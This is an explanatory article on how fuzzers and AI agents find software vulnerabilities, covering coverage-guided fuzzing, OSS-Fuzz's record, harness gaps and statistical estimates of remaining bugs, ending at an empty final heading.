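# Testing how well AI systems find software vulnerabilities: fuzzing, continuous testing and long-undetected bugs

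## Fuzzing, continuous testing and what counts as a bug found

In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer runs software on very many generated inputs and checks for failures. The name comes from a class project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin in 1988, in which random input crashed 25 to 33 percent of the Unix utilities tested. Since 2016 Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and rebuilds its tests as their code changes. AI systems built on large language models now find new bugs in the same projects. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* includes a statement in which the company AISLE claimed to have discovered all twelve vulnerabilities in the January 2026 security release of OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on.

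When an AI system finds a new bug in software that fuzzers have tested for years, its developers offer the find as proof of what the system can do. The bug may be one that no fuzzer could have triggered, but it may also be in a part of the code that nobody had ever fuzzed, or it may be real but harmless. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a fuzzer works and of what people count as a find.

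### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

The most common fuzzers are coverage-guided. They record which parts of the program each input executes and use that record to choose what to try next. Suppose a small parser reads note files. It checks that the first four bytes are the letters N, O, T and E, one at a time, and stops at the first wrong one. It then reads the fifth byte as a number, n. If at least n more bytes follow, it copies n of them into a 16-byte space in memory. The programmer forgot to check that n is at most 16.

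According to *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025), testing starts from seeds, which are sample inputs that people usually write by hand. A real note file would make the best seed, but this example uses 40 zero bytes to make the task harder. The fuzzer mutates the seed, for example by overwriting a byte, swapping two blocks, inserting a word from a dictionary or splicing in part of another seed, and runs the parser on the result. Instructions that the compiler has added to the parser record which branches the run took. Nearly every mutated file fails at the first letter, and the fuzzer discards it. Eventually one file begins with N and reaches the check for O. No earlier input had got that far, so the fuzzer saves the file to the corpus, its working collection of inputs, and mutates it in turn.

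This feedback makes the search much faster. Blind guessing has to get all four letters right at once, a chance of 1 in 256⁴, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At a thousand runs a second, that takes about 50 days on average. With feedback, the fuzzer can find the letters one at a time. If each mutation puts a random value into one random byte of the 40, and the fuzzer always works on its newest saved file, it finds the next letter about once in 40 × 256 = 10,240 runs. Finding all four takes about 41,000 runs, or less than a minute. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual of a widely used fuzzer, includes the log of a real run that progressed in this way, on a toy function that fails on the input "HI!". The count of covered code rose from 2 at the start to 3 at the 144th input and 6 at the 1,696th, and the function crashed soon afterwards.

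Once the header is right, any value from 17 to 35 in the fifth byte makes the note parser write past the end of its 16-byte space. The program may well keep running, because the extra bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory. *Efficient Greybox Fuzzing to Detect Memory Errors* (2022) describes such errors as "silent" and hard to detect during fuzzing. Testers therefore compile in extra checks, called sanitizers, that stop the program at a forbidden operation and report the kind of error and its place in the code. The fuzzer then saves the file that caused the error as a proof-of-concept input, which triggers the bug each time the program reads it.

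The file that triggers the bug makes the program run only lines that a harmless note with n set to 5 would also run. Coverage guided the fuzzer to the faulty line, but the fuzzer found the fifth byte that triggers the bug by luck.

### What the harness decides

A fuzzer produces raw bytes, but most functions in a library take other kinds of input. Somebody therefore has to write a harness, also known as a fuzz target, which is a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to one part of the code under test. LLVM's manual requires that a harness tolerate any input, whether empty, huge or malformed, and that it never exit. It should also be fast and do the same thing each time it gets the same bytes. Narrow harnesses usually work better than broad ones, so a library that reads several file formats should have a separate harness for each.

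A fuzzer cannot find a bug in code that no harness calls, because that code never runs. If the note library also has a function for writing notes, but its only harness calls the reader, years of fuzzing leave the writer untested. Something similar happened to GStreamer, the GNOME desktop's multimedia framework. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two active harnesses, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and that those two covered around 19 percent of GStreamer's code.

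A harness can miss vulnerabilities in the function it calls. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes a function in the cJSON library that already had a human-written harness. A second harness for the same function exposed a new vulnerability. According to Google, the same lines can behave differently under different flags and configurations, and a count of executed lines does not capture this.

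### A bug's way through OSS-Fuzz

Suppose the note parser belongs to a project in OSS-Fuzz and the faulty copying step enters its code on a Monday. The service rebuilds the project with sanitizers, normally once a day. (If the build fails, fuzzing stops, and GitHub found that this had happened to more than one enrolled project without the developers noticing.) ClusterFuzz, which runs the fuzzers on Google's machines, picks up the new build, and on Tuesday one of its inputs triggers the error. ClusterFuzz checks whether it has seen the same crash before, then shortens the input. For the note parser, 22 bytes are enough: the four letters, the number 17 and 17 bytes to copy. ClusterFuzz also searches back through the project's versions for the change that introduced the bug.

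The report goes privately to the project's members. After they change the code, ClusterFuzz reruns the saved input and closes the report if the error no longer occurs. Under the rules in Google's *Architecture*, the report becomes public when ClusterFuzz verifies the fix or 90 days after filing, whichever comes first.

Continuous fuzzing is well suited to catching newly introduced bugs. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) wrote in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service often caught a bug within hours of the change that caused it. It is less clear whether continuous fuzzing also suits old, deep bugs, because it runs in short, frequent sessions on changing code, while much of the earlier research was on long runs on a single version. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) treats as an open question whether findings about long runs apply to continuous fuzzing.

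In 2017, five months after its launch, OSS-Fuzz served 47 projects, processed 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, of which Chang and colleagues classed 264 as potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025, the date of the latest full count, the service had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects (Google, *OSS-Fuzz*). GitHub has since put the number of projects at more than 1,300. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google's announcement that the service will now attach AI-written patches to some of its reports, gives only a rough total of "tens of thousands of bugs".

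### Crash, bug, vulnerability

Google counts bugs and vulnerabilities separately, and claims about AI systems are hard to read without the same care. Four terms matter.

| Term | Meaning | In the note parser | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | A run that fails, or that a sanitizer stops | One file overruns the 16-byte space | Running the file again |
| Bug | A defect in the code, which may cause many different crashes | The missing check on n | Tracing the crash to its cause |
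| Vulnerability | A bug that an attacker could use to do harm | A crafted file can overwrite other data | A judgement about what the error makes possible |
| Exploitable vulnerability | A vulnerability that an attacker can use under real conditions | A mail program runs the parser on attachments from strangers, and the overwriting does damage | Evidence that hostile input gets there and has its effect |

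A sanitizer's report confirms the crash by showing that a particular build broke a particular rule on a particular input, which anyone with the build and the input can check. This is strong evidence of a bug, though not always in the software under test. In one of Google's examples, a sanitizer stopped the compression library Snappy for reading released memory, but the fault was in the harness, which had released the memory too early. Projects also disagree over what counts as a bug. By 2017 OSS-Fuzz had reported over 300 cases of programs running out of time or memory, and some projects did not consider these bugs.

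The sanitizer helps little further down the table, because the answer depends on how people use the software. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, gives the example of a function that executes commands, which may be what a library is for. It becomes a vulnerability if it is an unintended side effect, and an exploitable one only if untrusted data can flow into it. Practical limits also matter. GitHub describes a memory error in Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, whose demonstration took 12 hours to run, which made a real attack unrealistic. Actual attacks are a separate matter, and they are rare. According to Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), attackers had been seen using only 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed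 in 2026.

Two systems can rank differently depending on what is counted as a bug found. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine of its Chrome browser. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, and Big Sleep is an agent, a language model that works in a loop with software tools. Between April and September 2026, Big Sleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316. Among reports marked as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led by 178 to 95, but many of those were duplicates, and the software had not recognised all of them. For example, ClusterFuzz closed one report on the day it filed it, most likely because the fix for another bug had made the crash disappear. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that nobody had marked as duplicates or as intended behaviour and that had led to at least one fix. By that count, Big Sleep led by 45 to 37.

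### How an agent searches

A fuzzer learns about a program by running it, whereas an agent usually starts by reading the code. In the note parser, the agent may notice that n comes straight from the file and that no line compares it with 16. It then hypothesizes that a larger n will overrun the space, writes a 22-byte file to test this, and runs the file on a build with sanitizers. If the agent read the code correctly, a single run exposes the overrun, which took the fuzzer tens of thousands of runs to find.

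Big Sleep works in roughly this way on V8. Once a day it gets the latest code changes with a prompt to review them and write a test case for any bug it finds. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, divides the work among several agents. One maps the code, and a person reviews the map. Others locate the places where outside input enters, collect the permission checks and filters around each, propose possible flaws and test them against the code. Mandiant's consultants then try to reproduce the remaining flaws and discard any they cannot.

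Reading gives access to bugs that no sanitizer would stop. Stöckli says that language models are especially good at spotting inconsistencies, such as an access check that is present on several entry points of a web service and missing from a similar one. Nothing crashes when the check is missing. The weakness is one of scale. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) objects that a single general coding agent holds one hypothesis at a time and fills its working memory after a sliver of a large code base. (The "harness" of that title is the software around the model, more often known as a scaffold, and has nothing to do with a fuzzer's harness.)

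A fuzzer reports failures that have occurred, whereas an agent can report a bug that does not exist. Kilian and Ingram write that purely agentic scanners often have a high rate of false positives, and claim a near-zero rate for OSS-Fuzz, their own employer's service. Even a real crash is not always a new bug that needs fixing. Only 37 of Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerability reports, for example, passed Groß's test. An agent meets the same standard of proof as a fuzzer if it has to provide a working input and a sanitizer report with every claim.

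An agent can use a fuzzer, but in late 2024 two Google teams were still taking separate approaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* describes how the OSS-Fuzz team used language models to improve fuzzing, while the Big Sleep team had its agent imitate a human researcher. The OSS-Fuzz team had a model draft harnesses, repair those that did not compile, try them out and sort the resulting crashes. An ordinary fuzzer generated the test inputs. In one project the number of covered lines rose from 77 to 5,434. The work found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was an OpenSSL flaw, CVE-2024-9143, which Google reported on September 16, 2024, and which was fixed a month later. Google believes that the flaw was about two decades old and that no existing human-written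 harness could have found it. If so, the model contributed a harness that reached the flawed code, and the fuzzer produced the input that triggered the flaw. The find is good evidence that a model can write useful harnesses for well-tested software, but not that the model could have spotted the flaw by reading the code.

More recent agents have chosen fuzzing without being told to use it. The security firm Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to find a certain class of bug in zlib, a compression library that OSS-Fuzz already covers, and let it choose the method. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that the agent wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points rather than reading the source at length, and that it used sanitizer builds and seeds from the library's existing tests. It set aside one genuine crash because a calling program would almost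 never create the conditions for it. Trail of Bits worked in partnership with OpenAI and withheld the findings until zlib's maintainers could fix them, so outsiders could not yet check the results. GitHub now offers a ready-made workflow for fuzzing with an agent, which Morales (2026) describes in *AI-powered fuzzing with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent*.

Contrasting AI with fuzzing is therefore often misleading, and sometimes the decisive step is simpler than either. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists a memory error in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method, that was found when FuzzingBrain repaired a broken harness. By FuzzingBrain's own dating, the error had been there for 25 years.

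## What a long fuzzing record implies about the bugs that remain

When a harness is broken, as the one for OpenSSL's DES code was, an absence of crashes is no evidence about the code it was meant to test. With a working harness, billions of runs of the same code without a failure are evidence that the kind of inputs the fuzzer generates rarely make that code fail. Statistical methods can estimate the probability of failure per input, but the estimate depends on how the fuzzer chose its inputs.

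### The rule of three

Suppose that every input has the same chance p of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that n inputs all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n inputs without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of failure per input is below 3/n. After a thousand inputs that limit is 0.3 percent, and after a billion it is 3 in a billion.

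In 2017, OSS-Fuzz ran about 210 billion inputs a day for each project, if it divided them evenly. If the assumptions held, one day without a failure would limit a project's chance of failure per input to less than 1.4 in 100 billion.

This limit does not cap the number of bugs. A program with one bug that is triggered by one input in a trillion meets the limit, and so does a program with ten such bugs. We also can't infer much from the limit about attackers, who do not pick inputs at random and will send the one bad input in a trillion if they know it. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) recalls an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that no amount of fuzzing that finds no bugs, even a year of it, justifies any confidence that a program has no vulnerabilities.

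### Testing as species discovery

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing failed during a fuzzing run. A fuzzer records much more than that, and Böhme borrows methods from ecology to make use of it. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest will miss some species, and the best clue to how many is the number of species found only once. If there are many of these, the ecologist has probably missed many others. In Böhme's framework, STADS ("Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species"), each input is an individual and the behaviour it causes, such as the path it takes through the code, is its species. A crash also counts as a species.

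The Good–Turing estimate turns this clue into a probability. If a fuzzer has run n inputs and f₁ behaviours have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input shows something new is about f₁/n. This is because any of the n inputs could have come last, and it would then have shown something new only if no other input had caused the same behaviour, which is true of f₁ of them. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, introduces the estimate through Alan Turing and the German Enigma cipher machine.

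Böhme tried the method by fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, an image library, for a week with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a popular coverage-guided fuzzer. After 12 hours AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. At AFL's speed, the expected wait for a new path was a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, the chance had fallen to 8 in 10 million, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. Figures like these help an engineer decide when to stop. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of ending a run once it finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes.

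AFL found no crash in libjpeg-turbo all week. Residual risk is the chance that the next input reveals a bug when a run has found none so far. A first crash would be a new behaviour, so the residual risk cannot be higher than the chance of seeing a new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the Good–Turing figure as an upper bound on the chance of an error. The rule of three, applied to the same 12 hours, gives a limit of 4.7 in 100 million, about 150 times lower. The lower figure is harder to trust because it does not account for AFL getting better at reaching new code as it runs.

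Böhme also estimated how many paths AFL would find if it ran forever. The estimate adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of paths already found, where f₂ is the number of paths that occurred exactly twice. The formula's total fell from about 6,400 paths after 12 hours to about 5,200 after 24 hours, which is fewer than the 5,392 AFL had actually found by the end of the week. Even a perfect estimate would cover only what AFL could find, not everything the library can do. In a footnote, Böhme restricts all his statistical claims to AFL's search space, meaning the inputs AFL can generate by mutating its seeds.

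### How a fuzzer's learning distorts the estimate

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that the inputs come from the same distribution. This holds for a blackbox fuzzer, which ignores the results of earlier runs. But a coverage-guided fuzzer builds on what it has already found, so the distribution of its inputs changes as it runs.

The note parser from the previous section shows how the rule of three can mislead. With the same seed and mutations as before, there is a 61 percent chance that the fuzzer's first 5,000 files all fail at the first letter. The rule would then put the chance of a crash per input below 3 in 5,000, or 1 in 1,667. But once the fuzzer has found all four letters and saved the file, one mutation in 539 triggers the overrun. That is about three times the supposed upper limit, although the parser is the same.

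This effect is known as adaptive bias. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk when applied to greybox (coverage-guided) fuzzing. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk reached her target might need a run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach it.

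Böhme was more optimistic in 2018. He had fuzzed six programs with AFL for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate despite the bias. But one of his forecasts for libjpeg-turbo was far too low. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5 percent of the statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent. AFL actually reached 83.3 percent, a jump Böhme attributes to its adaptive sampling.

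*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes and builds on two remedies proposed in the 2021 paper. The simpler one counts only the behaviours seen once since the fuzzer last saved a new seed, because the distribution changes only when it saves one. The resulting estimate is sometimes still too low. The better one keeps a separate Good–Turing estimate for each saved seed and averages them, giving more weight to seeds the fuzzer chooses more often.

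Lee and Böhme also found that the estimate can be too high. Pieces of code depend on one another, so the first input to enter a rarely used part of a program may execute hundreds of new pieces at once. In their illustration, the hundredth input raises the number of pieces seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 inputs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that executed at least one such piece. There are 3, so their estimate is 0.03.

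They tested this on eight programs with a blackbox fuzzer. In one run on the font library FreeType, the fuzzer had reached 425 pieces of code exactly once after a day, but these came from only 59 inputs. When the fuzzer then ran as many inputs again, 58 of them reached something new, whereas the usual method would have predicted 425. Across the eight programs, an engineer who used the usual method to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time. A figure for residual risk can be far too low for a coverage-guided fuzzer or far too high for a blackbox one, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know how it was calculated.

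### Why each new bug costs more than the last

An estimate for the next input doesn't predict what a much larger effort would find. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how the number of bugs found grows with the number of machines, using three sets of programs and more than four years of processor time.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
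| 25 programs from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, each with a known vulnerability | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs, including OpenSSL and Wireshark | AFL | 96 hours, or 90 days for libxml2 | 10 |

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by taking the record of an ordinary run and dividing all its times by two, four, eight and so on. This assumes that twice as many machines generate twice as many inputs a minute. Real machines lose time sharing their discoveries, so the results overstate how well large fleets perform. They also removed the seeds that came with the OSS-Fuzz programs, because many runs with those seeds had stopped finding anything new shortly after they began, which left little to measure.

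More machines can find the same bugs much faster. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to find a crash in 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs, and 512 machines would take less than a minute. The second figure is the first divided by 512, so the speedup is more an assumption of the study than a discovery. Finding new bugs was harder, because each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities. A steady increase in bugs therefore required an exponential increase in machines. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the vulnerability counts from the test suite with an R² above 97 percent, where 100 percent is a perfect fit.

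Bugs differ widely in how hard they are to trigger. If any one input has probability pᵢ of triggering bug i, a blackbox fuzzer will have found that bug after n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of bugs found is the sum of these probabilities. Each probability stays close to zero until n approaches 1/pᵢ, then climbs quickly towards one.

Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest bug, one in 2,000 triggers the next, one in 4,000 the next, and so on. A fuzzer needs about 1,000 inputs to find the first bug, 2,000 to find the second and 4,000 to find the third, so each doubling of the inputs adds about one bug. Finding ten more bugs takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many inputs. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes only twice as many machines, because the total number of inputs stays the same.

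Böhme and Falk apply this to an imaginary case. Google has stopped finding bugs in its software with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer for a month would then need 250 million machines to find five more, and might find fewer. If this is right, long fuzzing protects code well against anyone who fuzzes it in the same way.

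The pattern is empirical and does not always hold. It fails if only one bug is left, or if all the remaining bugs are equally hard to find. AFL's results also fit the pattern less well than libFuzzer's. On three of the six programs, returns fell off even faster than the pattern predicts, and on Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight. On libxml2, an XML library, coverage rose unexpectedly late in the run, so Böhme and Falk extended the libxml2 runs to three months. They found two separate periods of steady growth, which suggests that a fuzzer that seems to have stopped making discoveries may still reach new code. The evidence on actual vulnerabilities comes from 25 programs whose bugs were already known.

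The computing power needed to find new bugs grows exponentially if the fuzzer stays the same. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, Cornelius Aschermann replied that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the computing power needed to find it by orders of magnitude. His example was a fuzzer that uses the grammar of its input format to cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. Changing the method can therefore expose bugs that using a hundred times as many machines would not.

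### A line that runs five million times

Suppose that a line of code fails only when a 32-bit field in the input holds one exact value. The field can hold 2³² values, or about 4.3 billion. If each execution of the line gets a uniformly random value, the chance that five million executions trigger the failure is

1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^5,000,000 ≈ 0.12 percent.

More than 998 of 1,000 such tests would miss the bug, although a coverage report marks the line as tested after one execution. For a 95 percent chance of finding the bug, the fuzzer would have to execute the line about 3 × 2³², or 13 billion, times. At a thousand executions a second, that takes about five months.

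The rule of three gives a correct limit here, even though the bug remains. Five million clean executions put the chance that an execution fails below 6 in 10 million, and the actual chance, 1 in 4.3 billion, is far below that.

Real fuzzers favor some values over others. Many try special values such as zero and the largest number that fits, and some watch the comparisons in a program and copy the compared values into their inputs. If the faulty code checks the field against a constant, such a fuzzer may find the value quickly. Tracing comparisons does not help in an example from GitHub, where a small web server divides by 4,312 minus a padding size that the client chooses, so it fails when the padding is exactly 4,312. The code never compares the padding with anything, so there is no compared value for the fuzzer to copy. In GitHub's demonstration, the fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times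 without finding the error.

Other kinds of feedback can help. GitHub notes that libFuzzer can find this bug if the compiler also traces the values used in divisions. A more general remedy, which GitHub calls value coverage, treats different ranges of a variable as different branches, so the fuzzer saves an input when the variable enters a new range. This creates a huge number of extra paths, so a person has to choose the few variables worth tracking.

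A person or a language model that reads the division can see at once that a padding of 4,312 makes the divisor zero, and can confirm it with one run. Their chance of finding the bug doesn't depend on how many random values passed before.

### What the record leaves open

Some inputs lie outside a fuzzer's search space, so running it on more machines does not find the bugs they trigger. According to GitHub, AFL limits inputs to 1 megabyte, while a known vulnerability in libxml2, CVE-2022-40303, needs an input of more than 2 gigabytes. Fuzzers also cut off slow runs, often after 1 to 10 milliseconds, and so miss bugs that take seconds to appear.

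The harnesses exclude further code, as they did with most of GStreamer. How much they exclude is hard to determine because nobody can decide in general whether a fuzzer could reach a given piece of code, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage*. An exact and efficient method would amount to solving the problem of proving software correct.

A clean record is also little evidence about errors that do not stop the program. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls the crash checks that fuzzers rely on "sound but not complete" because a crash indicates a real failure, but a program can return a wrong answer without crashing. The paper proposes estimating the remaining risk by making many small changes to a program and counting how many the tests miss. This would rank programs by their likely remaining defects but would not give the number.

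Years of fuzzing remove most of the bugs that the fuzzer's inputs trigger often and leave those that they trigger rarely or never. Some of the remaining bugs are hard to find by any method. Others, like the division by zero, are easy to find by reading the code, and still others need only a new harness or a different fuzzer setting. When a language model finds a bug in such code, the long fuzzing record is good evidence that the bug was hard for that fuzzer to find with those harnesses. Finding out whether it was also hard to find by other methods requires giving other tools the same code and a comparable budget.

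## What years of continuous fuzzing have caught and missed

OSS-Fuzz makes most of its bug reports, build logs and coverage reports public. Researchers have used these records to study how quickly continuous fuzzing catches bugs and why some bugs survive years of it.

### How old bugs are when OSS-Fuzz finds them

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues) covers 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 316 projects by October 2020. OSS-Fuzz took a median of 5 days to detect a bug, and the bugs that developers fixed took them a median of 5.3 days. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) covers 44,102 reports from the same service and gives a median of 324 days from a bug's introduction to its fix. Developers in that study wrote the fix a median of 2 days after OSS-Fuzz detected the bug, so slow repairs do not explain the longer time.

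The two teams dated the start of a bug differently. Ding and Le Goues took the date from ClusterFuzz. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClusterFuzz searches for it. ClusterFuzz takes one version of the project that crashes on the saved input and an earlier one that does not, tests a version halfway between them, and keeps halving the range until it has narrowed down when the crash began. Keller and colleagues started from the fix, looked up which earlier change had introduced the faulty lines, and used the date of that change.

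Suppose a programmer wrote the faulty copying step in the note parser in 2010, the project joined OSS-Fuzz in January 2020, and a fuzzer triggered the overrun five days later. No version from before 2020 has a harness, so ClusterFuzz cannot trace the crash back any further, and the bug counts as five days old. Tracing the faulty lines back to when they were written gives an age of ten years. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how long the fuzzer took once it could reach the code and the second measures how long people had been using the faulty parser.

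Such cases are common. Keller and colleagues traced 8,114 bugs to the change that introduced them, and 47 percent of these bugs predated their project's first OSS-Fuzz report. The tracing may identify the wrong change when a fix only works around the fault. They could calculate lifespans for fewer than one in five of the reports they collected.

Kato and colleagues cite the 324 days as evidence that vulnerabilities go undetected for a long time, but the figure includes the time to fix and covers all kinds of bugs. OSS-Fuzz marked only 21 percent of them as security-related. Neither median measures how long a typical bug survives in fuzzed code, because both leave out the bugs OSS-Fuzz has never found.

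Many of the bugs it has found are fairly harmless. Ding and Le Goues classed 52 percent as types that mainly make a program crash or hang, such as timeouts and running out of memory. Another 14 percent could expose data in memory, and 2 percent were writes past the end of a memory area, which can let an attacker run code. CVEs, the entries in the public list of vulnerabilities, referred to only 98 of the 23,907 bugs.

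Continuous fuzzing tends to find bugs most often just after a project enrols. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* covers 878 projects and about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, most of them run daily. Fuzzing found a bug in 36 percent of projects in their first session and in 20 percent in their second. The share was below 5 percent by the 26th session, then stayed at around 2.19 percent for thousands of sessions. At that rate, daily fuzzing finds a new bug in a project on about eight days a year.

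Some of these later bugs were only recently added to the code. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Zhu and Böhme in which about 77 percent of new bugs came from recent code changes. The old bugs that continuous fuzzing catches late are more useful for judging a claim about AI, because they show what years of testing can miss.

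### When the easy bugs seemed to be gone

People had already widely fuzzed and audited ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick, two libraries for editing and converting images, before they joined OSS-Fuzz. Work on enrolling ImageMagick began in December 2017, and GraphicsMagick joined in February 2018. The security researcher Hanno Böck had said that fuzzing ImageMagick used to turn up bugs easily, but that no trivial ones remained after a review by Google. OSS-Fuzz found security issues within hours of each enrolment, and more than 425 across the two libraries. Gaynor, one of the two people who enrolled them, gives this account in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*.

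Gaynor gives several reasons why the results differed from what experts expected. Each library has more than 100 decoders, mostly for different image formats, and he and his colleague generated a separate harness for each one. OSS-Fuzz also gave each harness about 30 processor cores when he last measured. Most people at the time fuzzed with AddressSanitizer, which catches reads and writes outside the permitted memory but not the use of memory that the program has never filled. MemorySanitizer catches that error, but it is awkward to set up because every library has to be compiled with it, which OSS-Fuzz does automatically.

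It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered most, since Gaynor did not test them separately. Even the speed of the first finds is ambiguous. With 100 harnesses and 30 cores for each, a library gets 3,000 core-hours of fuzzing every hour, which is four months of work for a single core. A bug that appeared within hours may still have been out of reach for a researcher with one computer. (*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* describes a typical session as around ten minutes a day, which conflicts with Gaynor's account of fuzzers that run indefinitely. Its sessions are best read as daily builds.)

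Böck's remark was reasonable given the fuzzing people had done by then, but it did not hold for fuzzing with new harnesses, another sanitizer and far more machines.

### Enrolled projects with little fuzzing

A project can be enrolled in OSS-Fuzz and still get little fuzzing. GStreamer, with its 29 vulnerabilities, had coverage of only about 19 percent, while GitHub reports 93 percent for the compression library bzip2. The neglected code was also easy for an attacker to reach, because on Ubuntu, GStreamer reads multimedia files to make thumbnails whenever a user opens a folder that contains them.

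Poppler, the PDF library, looks much better, with 16 harnesses and coverage of around 60 percent. But it relies on other libraries for tasks such as handling fonts and images. GitHub infers from their low coverage that OSS-Fuzz had not compiled them to report which branches they execute. If so, the fuzzer gets no feedback when an input reaches new code in one of them. The document viewer Evince, which uses Poppler, also came with a library for an older format, DjVu. The OSS-Fuzz build left that library out, so fuzzing Poppler did not test it. A GitHub researcher found a critical vulnerability in the DjVu library, and a colleague turned it into an attack that needed only one click from the victim.

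Exiv2, a library for handling the metadata in image files, joined OSS-Fuzz in 2021. The service found several vulnerabilities, but outside researchers were still reporting new ones in 2025. GitHub's explanation is that people who fuzz media libraries often concentrate on the code that reads files, because an attacker can easily supply a malicious file, and neglect the code that writes them. The code that writes files can also be exposed to attack, for example on a website that converts the images its users upload.

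GitHub picked these three projects because their bugs had survived, so they do not show how common such gaps are. Broader data suggest low coverage is normal. Only about a third of the C and C++ projects Görz and colleagues studied had more than 50 percent coverage, the level at which Google pays a reward. In July 2025, 1,665 of the 1,957 harnesses they examined, or 85 percent, were below 30 percent coverage, the threshold OSS-Fuzz's analysis tool uses to classify a harness as blocked.

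Even these percentages can be too high, because a compiler may remove code that no harness can reach, and the coverage report then leaves that code out of the total. Suppose a library has 10,000 lines, of which the harnesses can reach 4,000 and have executed 3,000. If the compiler removes the 6,000 unreachable lines, the report shows 75 percent coverage, although the fuzzers have executed only 30 percent of the library.

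Coverage can also fall over time. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, the number of executed lines stayed nearly constant while the code base grew, so the percentage of code covered fell steadily. Görz and colleagues found that most harnesses maintain their coverage well without updates, and the average decline is small. But about 5 percent lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update.

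The data-transfer tool curl had a worse failure. At the end of 2022, OpenSSL stopped building inside curl's fuzzing setup. Some of curl's harnesses still worked, so the overall build did not fail and nobody got a warning. According to Görz and colleagues, curl's fuzzing was ineffective for about a year, until developers fixed the problem in early 2024.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* that around 20 percent of OSS-Fuzz projects persistently fail to build. Kato and colleagues cite a lower figure of 9.41 percent, but that is the share of builds that fail, not the share of projects. In the median project only 5 percent of builds fail, so a minority of projects accounts for much of the failure.

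Zhao and colleagues built an AI agent, FuzzMedic, to repair such builds. It reads the error log, looks for the change that caused the failure, tries a repair and returns to an earlier state if the repair makes things worse. It fixed 62 of 128 failures that the team had reproduced. Maintainers of 28 projects also accepted 29 of its repairs. Three of the builds these repairs fixed had been failing for more than a year, and two had never succeeded, so they had provided no fuzzing since their projects enrolled.

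### What a working fuzzer still misses

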